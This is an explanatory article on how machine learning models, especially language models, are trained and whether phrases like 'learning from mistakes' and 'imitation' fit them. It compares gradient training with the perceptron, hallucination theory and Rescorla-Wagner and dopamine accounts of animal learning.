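# What "learning from mistakes" and "imitation" mean for trained machine learning models

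## How is a machine learning model trained?

In machine learning, engineers leave part of a computer program open and let a procedure fill it in from examples. The result is a model, a mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers to turn an input into an output. A spam filter, for example, is a small model that takes in an email and outputs the probability that it is junk. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word-piece that could come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build a whole answer.

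People say that machine learning models learn from their mistakes and imitate humans. How accurate these descriptions are depends on what changes inside the model, when it changes, and who or what determines the direction of the change.

### Weights, tokens and examples

The adjustable numbers are the model's weights. OpenAI's explainer for general readers, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, describes a model as large sets of such numbers together with the code that uses them. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models released six language models with *K2-Horizon* (2026), ranging from about 1 billion to 379 billion weights. The largest takes up 758 gigabytes of disk space. Before training, the weights typically hold random values and the output is gibberish. Training changes these values but not the model's structure.

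A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Five of the six K2-Horizon models share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and each time one of them runs, it outputs a probability for each token in that vocabulary.

A training example consists of an input and a target. For the spam filter, the input is an email and the target is the label "junk" or "not junk" that a person gave it. For a language model in its first stage of training, nobody needs to add labels, because ordinary text already contains the targets. *How a model got its weights*, by the cognitive scientist Trott, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and ___". The words before the gap are the input, and the target is whatever token came next in the original text, say "sugar". One long document yields thousands of examples, since almost every token in it can be the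 target for the tokens before it.

### Once round the loop

Take a sentence that OpenAI uses: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Suppose the original text went on with "right".

The model first produces its output. With random weights and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, it gives "right" a probability of roughly one in 250,000, about the same as "zoologist" or a semicolon. The training program then compares the output with the target and computes the loss, a number that measures how far apart they are. For a language model, the loss is high when the token that came next had a low probability, and it falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. The loss on this example depends only on the probability of "right", even though "around" and "back" would also have made good English here.

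The next step, backpropagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss. For every weight, the program works out whether the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger, and how steeply. It starts at the output end of the function and works back layer by layer, reusing intermediate results, so that a single backward pass covers all the weights. *How models are made*, a set of university lecture slides, presents this as assigning blame for one wrong guess. The image is helpful if "blame" is understood as a rate of change, since no single weight makes its own prediction about what comes after "turned".

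Finally, the program makes a gradient update, a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers often use "backpropagation" for both the gradient calculation and the update, though strictly it means only the calculation. After the update, the model would normally give "right" a slightly higher probability in the same sentence. The program then repeats the process with other text.

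In practice, each update uses an average over many examples. *Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage of a language model's development. They used about 8 million tokens for each update of their larger model, which has 32 billion weights. Its pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or well over half a million updates.

Trott describes a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and co-authors, who saved copies of fairly small language models throughout training and compared their predictions with simple counts of word sequences. After about a thousand updates, the models' predictions looked most like plain word frequency, with a high probability for "the" and a low one for "zoologist", whatever the context. Later they looked most like counts of word pairs, then of three-word, four-word and finally five-word sequences. No step in the training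 loop refers to grammar or to facts about the world, but the weights come to reflect them to the extent that doing so lowers the loss on the text.

### The life of a language model

Developers run this loop, or a variant of it, several times on different material. Ettinger and colleagues report the figures below for the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

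| Stage | Material | What supplies the target or score | Do weights change? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text | The next token of the text | Yes | About 45 days |
| Later pretraining | Smaller, more selective mixes, then long documents | The next token of the text | Yes | About 2.5 days |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | About 2.25 million prompts with answers | The next token of the demonstrated answer | Yes | About 2 days |
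| Training on preferences | 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | The choice of one answer over the other | Yes | Several days, with interruptions |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Answer checkers, code tests and another model acting as judge | Yes | About 5 days |
| Use after release | Whatever users type | Nothing | No | Open-ended |

**Pretraining** takes by far the most time and computing power, and gives a model most of its general knowledge of language and the world. Some of the text is synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. The K2 Team, for example, generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text to pretrain *K2-Horizon*. Many developers add a later phase that keeps the same next-token target but uses more carefully chosen material, such as long documents, worked reasoning, and code. After this, the model can continue almost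 any text, but it isn't yet a good assistant, because it may continue a question with another question instead of an answer.

**Fine-tuning on demonstrations** addresses that. The examples are now prompts with good responses, but the loss is still the one for next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. In the textbook version, people write the responses. For Olmo 3 Think, other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of them, and the developers then filtered the results, for instance by running test cases on the code.

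**Training on preferences** uses comparisons between answers. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the older procedure, in which human annotators, often paid contractors, rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then use its scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, has no reward model. It adjusts the language model's weights directly on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A person need not judge each pair. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected ones from a much weaker model with 0.6 billion, on the principle that a clear gap in quality matters more than the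 quality of either answer.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model produces attempts, something scores them, and the training program changes the weights so that attempts with high scores become more probable. There is no target text to copy. The score, called the reward, can come from a reward model or, when an answer can be checked mechanically, from a simple program. In the Olmo 3 training, for example, a mathematical answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't.

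The stages usually follow the order in the table, but they don't have to. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, follow that order and publish a separate set of weights for each stage, so anyone can download the same model before and after it was trained on demonstrations. For its largest model, the K2 Team put reinforcement learning before demonstrations. It trained five versions by reinforcement learning, one each for search, office-type work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then combined their weights into a single set, which took a few minutes, and fine-tuned the combined model on demonstrations.

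A model's weights normally stop changing once it is released. When somebody types a question into a chatbot, the model uses these fixed weights to calculate a reply, and only the intermediate numbers in the calculation vary from one question to the next. Earlier messages in a conversation can still affect a reply because the software feeds them in again as part of the input. Researchers call such effects in-context learning.

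A chatbot can still get better from one month to the next. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves by "further training on the conversations people have with it", unless the user opts out. The company does this in a new round of training, and the results reach users later. OpenAI also regularly introduces new models and retires old ones, according to its *What to expect when models change*. The weights can therefore change while the name on the screen stays the same. This confused users as early as 2023, when Willison (2023) relayed a statement by OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick that the models in the company's interface for programmers were static. Willison noted that the statement left out ChatGPT itself, which he suspected was updated far more often. The Olmo developers were more open about changing their model. They continued reinforcement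 learning for 21 days after the first release and released the result under a new version number, 3.1.

### Algorithm, model, developer

The sentence "The model learned to write code" mentions only the model, but the process it describes also involves a training algorithm and developers. The model is a function with adjustable weights. The training algorithm computes the loss or the reward and changes those weights. The developers choose the data, the targets, the scoring rules and when to stop training.

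*K2-Horizon* describes how developers combined the five versions of their largest model, tested the result and found gaps, including poor performance with unfamiliar formats of the software through which a model operates tools. They put together demonstrations aimed at those gaps and fine-tuned the model on them. The developers noticed the failures and decided what better performance would look like, which is the part of the process that most resembles a person learning from a mistake. The algorithm then changed the model's weights to lower a loss on the examples they supplied. In everyday speech, this whole process would be described as the model learning from its mistakes.

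Developers also decide small details. For the demonstrations of Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues removed answers that mentioned other model developers or were too repetitive. They ran the fine-tuning with four different step sizes, tested the most promising results with a set of informal "vibe-test" questions, and averaged the weights of two of them. The algorithm doesn't determine any of these choices, so a different team with the same algorithm and raw text would have ended up with a different model.

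Language that makes the machine the only actor hides the people who build and train it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that the expression "the AI decided" can obscure human decisions about design, training and deployment, and spread responsibility so widely that nobody bears it. Replacing "the model learned" with "the model was trained" only partly helps, because it still leaves out who trained the model, on what, and towards which target.

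The three roles partly overlap. Models write demonstrations for other models and judge their attempts, and in reinforcement learning a model is trained further on its own output. But people still decide which models write or judge, and which of their outputs to keep.

### Three phrases

Researchers, like laypeople, describe machines in human terms. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that such terms are common in work on language models and becoming more so.

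OpenAI tells its customers that the values of the weights shift slightly "as a model learns", and likens ChatGPT to a teacher who, after long study, can explain a subject without reciting the books. "Learns" here refers to the long run of gradient updates before release. The comparison with the teacher also supports the company's claim that its models keep no copies of their training data. That claim needs some care, because *How models are made* cites an audit of a well-known programming test in which leading models reproduced a problem's text or its published solution when given only the problem's identification number.

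Suppose a user tells a chatbot that it has given the wrong year for the moon landing, and the chatbot apologises and gives the right one. The user might say that it learned from its mistake, but its weights did not change during the exchange. People also use the phrase for reinforcement learning, where weights do change after failed attempts, and for pretraining. In pretraining, the "mistake" may be giving a low probability to the next word in the training text, such as "right", even when "around" would have fit just as well.

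People may say that a model imitates the way people write when, for example, it produces a thank-you letter to an aunt that a polite nephew could have written. Engineers use the word more loosely, to include training on another model's output. Ettinger and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on reasoning generated by Qwen3 32B, another language model, made Olmo 3 Think worse. They took this as a sign that the gains from "learning from imitation" were nearly used up.

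## Is the error that training reduces a mistake?

When engineers say that training reduces a model's error, they mean that it lowers the loss, which is not a count of wrong answers. The loss stays above zero even when a prediction is good, and it can be low when the model's output is false.

### What the loss measures

A language model first computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that they add up to one. The standard loss for training on text is cross-entropy. For a single token it is:

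loss = −log(probability of the token that came next)

With the natural logarithm, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

In terms of the raw scores, the same loss is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each score, minus the score of the token that came next. The slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is the token's probability minus one, and the slope with respect to any other token's score is that other token's probability. The program moves each score against its slope, which raises the score of the token in the text and lowers all the others.

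The sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___" can serve as an example again, this time with a vocabulary of three tokens. The model gives "right" a probability of 0.7, "around" 0.2 and "back" 0.1. If the next token in the text is "right", the model's first choice was correct, but the loss is 0.36 and training still updates the model. If the next token is "back", the loss is 2.30 and the update is larger. The table shows the result of one step of size 1, as if training could adjust the scores directly.

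| Token | Probability before | Slope if the text has "right" | Probability after | Slope if the text has "back" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.79 | +0.70 | 0.46 |
| around | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 | +0.20 | 0.22 |
| back | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.08 | −0.90 | 0.32 |

In the last column, the probability of "around" rises a little even though its score fell, because the score of "right" fell much further. Real training adjusts the weights behind the scores and takes far smaller steps, but the direction comes from this calculation. *How models are made* says backpropagation works on "one wrong guess", which fits only some cases, because there was no wrong guess when the text has "right".

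### An algorithm that changes only when it is wrong

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, published in 1958, comes closer to the everyday idea of learning from mistakes. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) sets out the procedure. The input is a list of numbers, and the label is +1 or −1. The program multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the sum. If the answer matches the label, the weights don't change. If it doesn't, the program adds the input to the weights (for a label of +1) or subtracts it (for −1).

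Suppose a spam filter of this kind counts two words, "winner" and "meeting", and has weights of −1 and 1. An email with "winner" twice and "meeting" once scores −1, so the filter passes it as genuine. If the label is "junk", the weights become 1 and 2, and the same email now scores 4. The correction also makes "meeting" count more towards junk, which may have to be undone after a later mistake.

The number of such corrections has a limit, known as the mistake bound. If each input, pictured as an arrow, has length at most r, and some choice of weights separates the two classes with a gap of at least ρ on either side of the boundary, then the perceptron makes at most r²/ρ² mistakes. With r = 10 and ρ = 1, the limit is 100 mistakes, whether the filter processes a thousand emails or a billion. The bound follows from how the length of the weights grows. Every correction moves the weights at least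 ρ further in the direction of the separating solution, so after M corrections their length is at least Mρ. Because corrections happen only on wrong answers, that length is also at most √M × r. Both can be true only if M is at most r²/ρ².

Mohri and Rostamizadeh credit the bound to Novikoff in 1962, though *Online Learning* (2019) notes that several others seem to have proved convergence earlier. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the bound doesn't depend on how many numbers describe each input. The textbook's version of the algorithm updates on wrong answers and also on right answers that fall too close to the boundary, and it calls both "margin mistakes".

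The guarantee also needs classes that a flat boundary can separate, and Mohri and Rostamizadeh point out that real data typically lack this property. The theory counts any disagreement with the label as a mistake, whether or not the label is correct. If two people label identical emails differently, the perceptron will keep making "mistakes" for as long as both emails appear in its data.

### Loss with nothing left to learn

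Cross-entropy has no such stopping point. A model that predicts tosses of a fair coin does best by giving heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and its loss is then 0.69 on every toss. A model that gives heads 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11 when heads comes up but 2.30 when tails does, for an average of 1.20. Even the best possible predictor therefore has an average loss well above zero, which statisticians call irreducible loss.

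The program would keep updating the perfect predictor too. Each head raises the score for heads and each tail lowers it, and over many tosses the changes cancel out. The same holds for the sentence about turning. If "right", "around" and "back" really follow those words in 70%, 20% and 10% of cases, the model's probabilities could not be better, but its average loss is still 0.80. Developers can't tell from the loss alone whether the model is poor or the text is hard to predict.

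### Which side is at fault?

People use "error" for three different things. An output can differ from its target, as when the model gives "back" a low probability and the text has "back". An output can also be false. Or it can fail by a standard that whoever produced it holds, as when a pianist who is trying to play an F sharp hits an F, which is a mistake but not a false statement. An output can also be false without being a mistake, as when a court stenographer takes down a witness's lie word for word.

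Suppose that a web page in the training text dates the first Moon landing to 1968. A model that gives "1969" a probability of 0.95 will have a high loss on that page, and the update will make the true year less probable. The model's output differs from the target because the target is false, so calling the difference the model's error assumes that the text is right.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave a test for deciding which side is at fault. In section 32 of her book *Intention* (1957), a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists have butter, but the basket has margarine. The shopper bought the wrong thing, and changing his list would not help, whereas the detective wrote down the wrong thing and must change his list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Intention* calls this difference by its modern name,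 "direction of fit".

In pretraining, the model's output is like the detective's list, because it has to fit whatever the text contains. A demonstration written for fine-tuning is more like the shopper's list, because it states what developers want the model to produce. The loss formula is the same for both, so the direction of fit depends on what people use the text for. The training program changes only the model. People, or software they set up for the purpose, make any changes to the text, as when the Olmo 3 developers removed bad demonstrations.

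A probability complicates the test further. If the detective had written "butter, 70% likely", one tub of margarine would not show that the entry was wrong. You would have to check many entries marked 70% to see whether butter turned up in about 70% of them. Forecasts that pass this check are called calibrated. Researchers who study animals also call the gap between what an animal expected and what happened a "prediction error", and that gap doesn't show that the expectation was unreasonable either.

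When a user asks a chatbot when people first landed on the Moon, the answer is correct only if it matches what happened. The answer "1968" is wrong however common it was in the training text.

### When the text is false

In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular belief, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models usually predict text better, so lower loss had come with more of these falsehoods. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. A model that repeats a common misconception may be accurately predicting what people write.

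That result is now mainly of historical interest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which training on human preferences and related methods reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' output. These later stages of training have different targets, which people choose partly because they are true.

### How true text can lead to false answers

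However, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining would lead to wrong answers even if every sentence in the training text were true. As an example, they asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. From many sentences of the form "X was born on", the model has learned that a date is likely to come next, but it has no information about which one. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the loss is 5.9 whatever the true date is. If it puts 90% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, the loss on a sentence that does contain a date rises to 8.2. Sentences of this form usually contain a date, so training favours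 the even spread. When the software then picks a date to output, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, even though the model's probabilities were reasonable.

To make this general, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter if one counts a statement as valid whenever its probability exceeds a certain threshold. Their theorem then says that

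rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − (number of valid statements ÷ number of invalid ones) − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. For birthdays the division yields a small number, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. Cross-entropy keeps δ small as well, since a model with a large δ could lower its loss simply by rescaling its probabilities. What remains is the sorting, and no method can sort true birthdays from false ones if it has never come across them.

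The theorem also implies that, for facts that follow no pattern, the rate of false answers after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The share of facts seen only once matters because it is a good estimate of how much never appears in the data at all. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the argument, which left out questions and "I don't know" answers.

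The bound does not explain some falsehoods. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear many times in training text. They suggest that the models store such information poorly. The theorem also covers only pretrained models. In *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary for general readers, OpenAI stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. For example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and otherwise output "I don't know".

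### A grading scheme that favours guessing

Later training could therefore teach models to abstain more often, but the usual tests favor guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine marked answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, will get a model that guesses.

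The 2026 article shows that whether a change looks like an improvement can depend on the grading. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5 a set of 4,326 factual questions, then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 under a rule that deducted a point for each wrong answer.

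The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. For example, a question might include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right, because a wrong answer loses three points. In general, with a penalty of t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score exactly when the chance of being right is greater than t. This is a sensible reform of the tests, but developers should still be held responsible for which scores they train and select for.

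### Can a model hold itself to a standard?

A stopped clock shows the wrong time without having made a mistake. People, not the clock, set the standard and notice the failure. The question is whether the same is true of a language model.

A mistake needs a standard that can differ from how things seem to the one who makes it. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a private sensation returns. The diarist can check an entry only against the impression that this is S again. Whatever seems right will be right, so Wittgenstein concluded that we can't speak of "right" here. Training does supply something like the needed standard, because the target is independent of the model's output. But developers choose the target, and the training program compares the output with it.

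In the 1980s the philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan argued that a standard can come from history, without anyone applying it. On their accounts, an inner state has a function if states of its kind exist because of what they did in the past. When the state fails in that function, it can misrepresent the world. One of Dretske's examples is a bacterium with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets point it downwards, away from the oxygen-rich water that would kill it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims up into that water and dies. Training seems to provide a similar history, since gradient updates preserve whatever internal states helped to lower the loss. If one of those states came to track whether a city is in France, the model would be getting something wrong when Florence activated it.

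Dretske saw a difficulty with the bacterium example. The function of the magnets may be only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly. This worry is more serious for language models. Pretraining favours states that help to match the text, so a model that repeats a popular misconception may be functioning exactly as it was trained to. Reinforcement learning on correct answers gives a better reason to speak of a function tied to truth, but it also favours confident guesses if answers are graded only as right or wrong. Having a function also falls short of holding a standard, since a weak heart fails in its function but nobody says that it made a mistake.

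Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, takes the opposite position. He argues that producing outputs that fit a pattern is different from following a rule, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can challenge you and you must answer for what you say. With language models, the people who read the output do all the checking and carry all the responsibility. On his view, no test of a model's behaviour could change this, because following a rule depends on the model's position among people. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

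This argument is persuasive about responsibility, because nobody can hold a chatbot to account for a wrong date as they could an encyclopaedia's editor. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model that has been told a standard applies it to its own answers, which is a narrower question that experiments can address.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using the kind of rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of abstention from 20% to 91%. With this line in place, raising the threshold (the required chance of being right) from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when a higher threshold should raise it. Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be correct,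 so that they only had to compare that number with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04.

Larger models respond more to the stated penalty. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more often as the penalty rose, but all four still answered too often. When the penalty was three or nine points, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The wording of the instruction matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find wordings that reliably made it abstain.

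## How does this compare with the way people and animals learn from errors?

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how an animal comes to expect food, or a shock, after a signal. Suppose a rat hears a tone shortly before each meal. After every meal, the rat's expectation changes by this amount:

change in expectation = rate × (what happened − what the rat expected)

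In a simple example, food counts as 1, no food counts as 0, the rate is 0.3, and the rat starts out expecting nothing. On the first trial the difference is 1, so the expectation rises to 0.30. On the second the difference is 0.70, and 30% of that raises the expectation to 0.51. The third trial raises it to 0.66. The rat learns less each time because the food surprises it less. If the experimenter then sounds the tone and withholds the food, the difference is negative and the expectation drops to 0.46.

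Nobody can observe an animal's expectation directly. Rescorla and Wagner called it "associative strength". *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) notes that this term has no clear definition apart from the link between the signal and the animal's response, such as salivating.

### One formula, two fields

Engineers already had this formula. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a rule for training an artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs like a perceptron. The output in the formula is that sum:

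change in a weight = rate × input × (target − output)

If the input is 1 when the tone sounds and 0 when it doesn't, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with different names for the quantities. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out the match in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* (Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) describes the Rescorla-Wagner model as basically a version of the engineers' rule with some extra assumptions, and backpropagation as that rule's generalised form for networks with more layers. A language model's training follows the same pattern at the output, where each token's score changes in proportion to the target (1 or 0) minus the probability the model gave that token.

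The formula also explains a finding called blocking. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats on one signal until they fully expected the outcome, then added a second signal alongside it. The rats learned almost nothing about the second signal, although it came just before the outcome every time. This counted against the older view that animals link any two events that occur close together.

Suppose the first signal is a light and the second a tone. The rule adds up the expectations from all the signals present. After training with the light alone, the light contributes 1 and the tone 0, so when the two appear together the rat expects exactly the food it gets, and the tone stays at 0. If the rat gets both signals together from the start, each gains 0.30 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and both end up at 0.5. The rule also predicts that a bigger meal will restore learning about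 the tone, because the rat then gets more food than the light led it to expect, and experimenters have found this too.

Blocking may occur outside the laboratory. *Ears Wide Shut* reports that none of more than 1,100 people had ever noticed that the sounds of an arriving lift indicate whether it is going up or down. Blocking could explain this if they had already learned to look at the lights. But the effect is less dependable than textbooks suggest. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failed attempts to replicate it. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) attributes the failures to their methods, including the choice of signals and a single control procedure. The effect can also be small in people. In one experiment in *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations*, 200 participants estimated how likely various cues were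 to cause an allergy, and their average estimate was 0.55 for blocked cues and 0.61 for comparable ones.

Other findings don't fit the formula. A rat that has heard a tone many times with no consequence is later slower to learn that the tone signals food. Under the formula, those early trials should have had no effect, because the rat expected no food and got none. Rats also learn the layout of a maze while exploring it without reward.

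Dawson (2008) showed that a simple artificial network and the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal learning are formally equivalent but can make different predictions about conditioning experiments, because they carry out their calculations differently.

### Dopamine and the juice that didn't come

The Rescorla-Wagner rule makes one update per trial, so it can't represent when the food is due. In the 1980s Sutton and Barto extended it to successive moments. In their method, temporal-difference learning, the learner predicts at each moment how much reward is still to come. Leaving out a factor that makes later rewards count for less, the error at any moment is:

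error = reward now + prediction for the next moment − prediction for this moment

A learner can compute this without waiting for the final outcome. Researchers later used the method to train programs that played backgammon and chess at a high level.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, later presented evidence that brains might use something similar. They compared the formula with recordings from single neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections between other neurons change. A monkey saw a small light, touched a lever and received a drop of fruit juice. The comparison below counts each drop as a reward of 1.

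| Situation | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | What the neurons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives unexpectedly | 0 | +1 | Fired a burst after the juice |
| After training, juice arrives | +1 | 0 | Fired a burst at the light, with no response to the juice |
| After training, juice fails to arrive | +1 | −1 | Fired a burst at the light, then fell below their normal rate |

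Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded this way. In the last case, the dip came more than a second after the light, exactly when the juice was due, although nothing in the room marked that moment.

The monkey missed the juice because it responded wrongly. In everyday terms it made a mistake, but the formula doesn't include whether the response was correct. The error would still be −1 if the monkey had responded correctly and the juice tube had been blocked.

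Later experiments tested whether dopamine activity causes learning by controlling the neurons directly. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 study in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats at the moment when blocking should have prevented the rats from learning about a second signal. The rats then learned about it. Other researchers switched dopamine neurons off, and this had the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

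But many dopamine neurons don't follow the formula, and some respond when an animal gets a different reward of about the same value, even though the error in value should be near zero. The rat experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* are also evidence against a pure value signal. When researchers triggered dopamine bursts during training, the rats linked the preceding cues to the particular events that followed, including events with no value, but the cues did not become valuable in themselves.

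Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed replacing the prediction-error account with one in which an animal that gets a reward looks back for what came before it, rather than constantly predicting what comes next. In one of their eleven tests, mice with no experience of the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Under the prediction-error account, the dopamine response should start high and shrink a little as the mice get used to the place, but it grew, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, the researchers stopped giving a reward after a familiar signal, and the signal still produced dopamine well after the mice had stopped responding to it.

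Defenders of prediction error, including one researcher writing in The Transmitter, replied that Jeong and colleagues had tested only simple versions of temporal-difference learning. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the original signal and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different signal came before the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The researchers concluded that the backward-looking model could not explain this, but that temporal-difference learning could if it represented the gaps between trials properly. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes this conclusion because the mice may have treated the two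 signals as alike, which would have preserved the original association.

A newer result is hard to reconcile with any rule that has a fixed learning rate per trial. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of mice on the same tone and sugar water, with 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 for the other. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn, and the second only 8.8. Both took about an hour and a half, so having more than ten times as many trials did not help the first group learn sooner. The study comes from the same laboratory as the backward-looking model, which predicts this pattern, so replication elsewhere would be valuable. Ordinary model training has no such effect, because a gradient update is the same whether the computer processes the next example a millisecond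 or a week later.

The dispute is unresolved, and Dudhabhate and Costa think the field may soon either greatly improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it. The comparison with language models is also limited because the dopamine signal that Schultz and colleagues described is a single number, representing whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, that reaches many parts of the brain at once. In pretraining, a language model gets a separate difference between prediction and target for every token in its vocabulary, and backpropagation uses these to compute a separate adjustment for every weight.

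### Could a brain run backpropagation?

The strength of a synapse, the junction where one neuron acts on another, is the closest thing in a brain to a weight. Backpropagation is easy for a computer because it has every weight in memory and reuses them when it works backwards from the loss. A synapse has no access to such a record. Signals normally travel along a nerve fibre in one direction, so for backpropagation the brain would need a second set of connections to carry the error back, and their strengths would have to keep matching those of the first set throughout learning.

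The cortex has many connections that run backwards, from later stages of processing to earlier ones. But as Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues acknowledge in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), the brain appears to use them to influence what neurons are doing at the time, for example in attention. The backward pass in a computer leaves the model's activity unchanged and only calculates changes to the weights.

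Lillicrap and colleagues propose that the brain could make use of this obstacle. Backward connections might push earlier neurons towards activity that would have given a better output. The difference between each neuron's activity before and after the push could then serve as its local error signal, and its synapses could change accordingly without a separate channel for errors. The backward connections may not need to match the forward ones exactly. In 2016 Lillicrap and other colleagues showed that small networks can learn when the error travels back through fixed random weights, because the forward weights gradually come to roughly match them. But in tests two years later, led by Sergey Bartunov with Lillicrap among the co-authors, this method and several related ones did much worse than backpropagation on a large collection of photographs.

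In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that the brain may follow a different principle, which they call prospective configuration. In their example, a bear fishing in a river has learned to expect the sound of water and the smell of salmon when it sees the river. One day an ear injury keeps the bear from hearing the water, but it can still smell the salmon. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that both expectations share, so next time the bear would also expect less smell, even though its expectation of smell was correct. In prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into a pattern that matches what the bear sensed, smell without sound, and the connections then change to make that pattern easier to reach. The connection to smell strengthens to compensate for the weakened shared connections, so the bear still expects to smell salmon.

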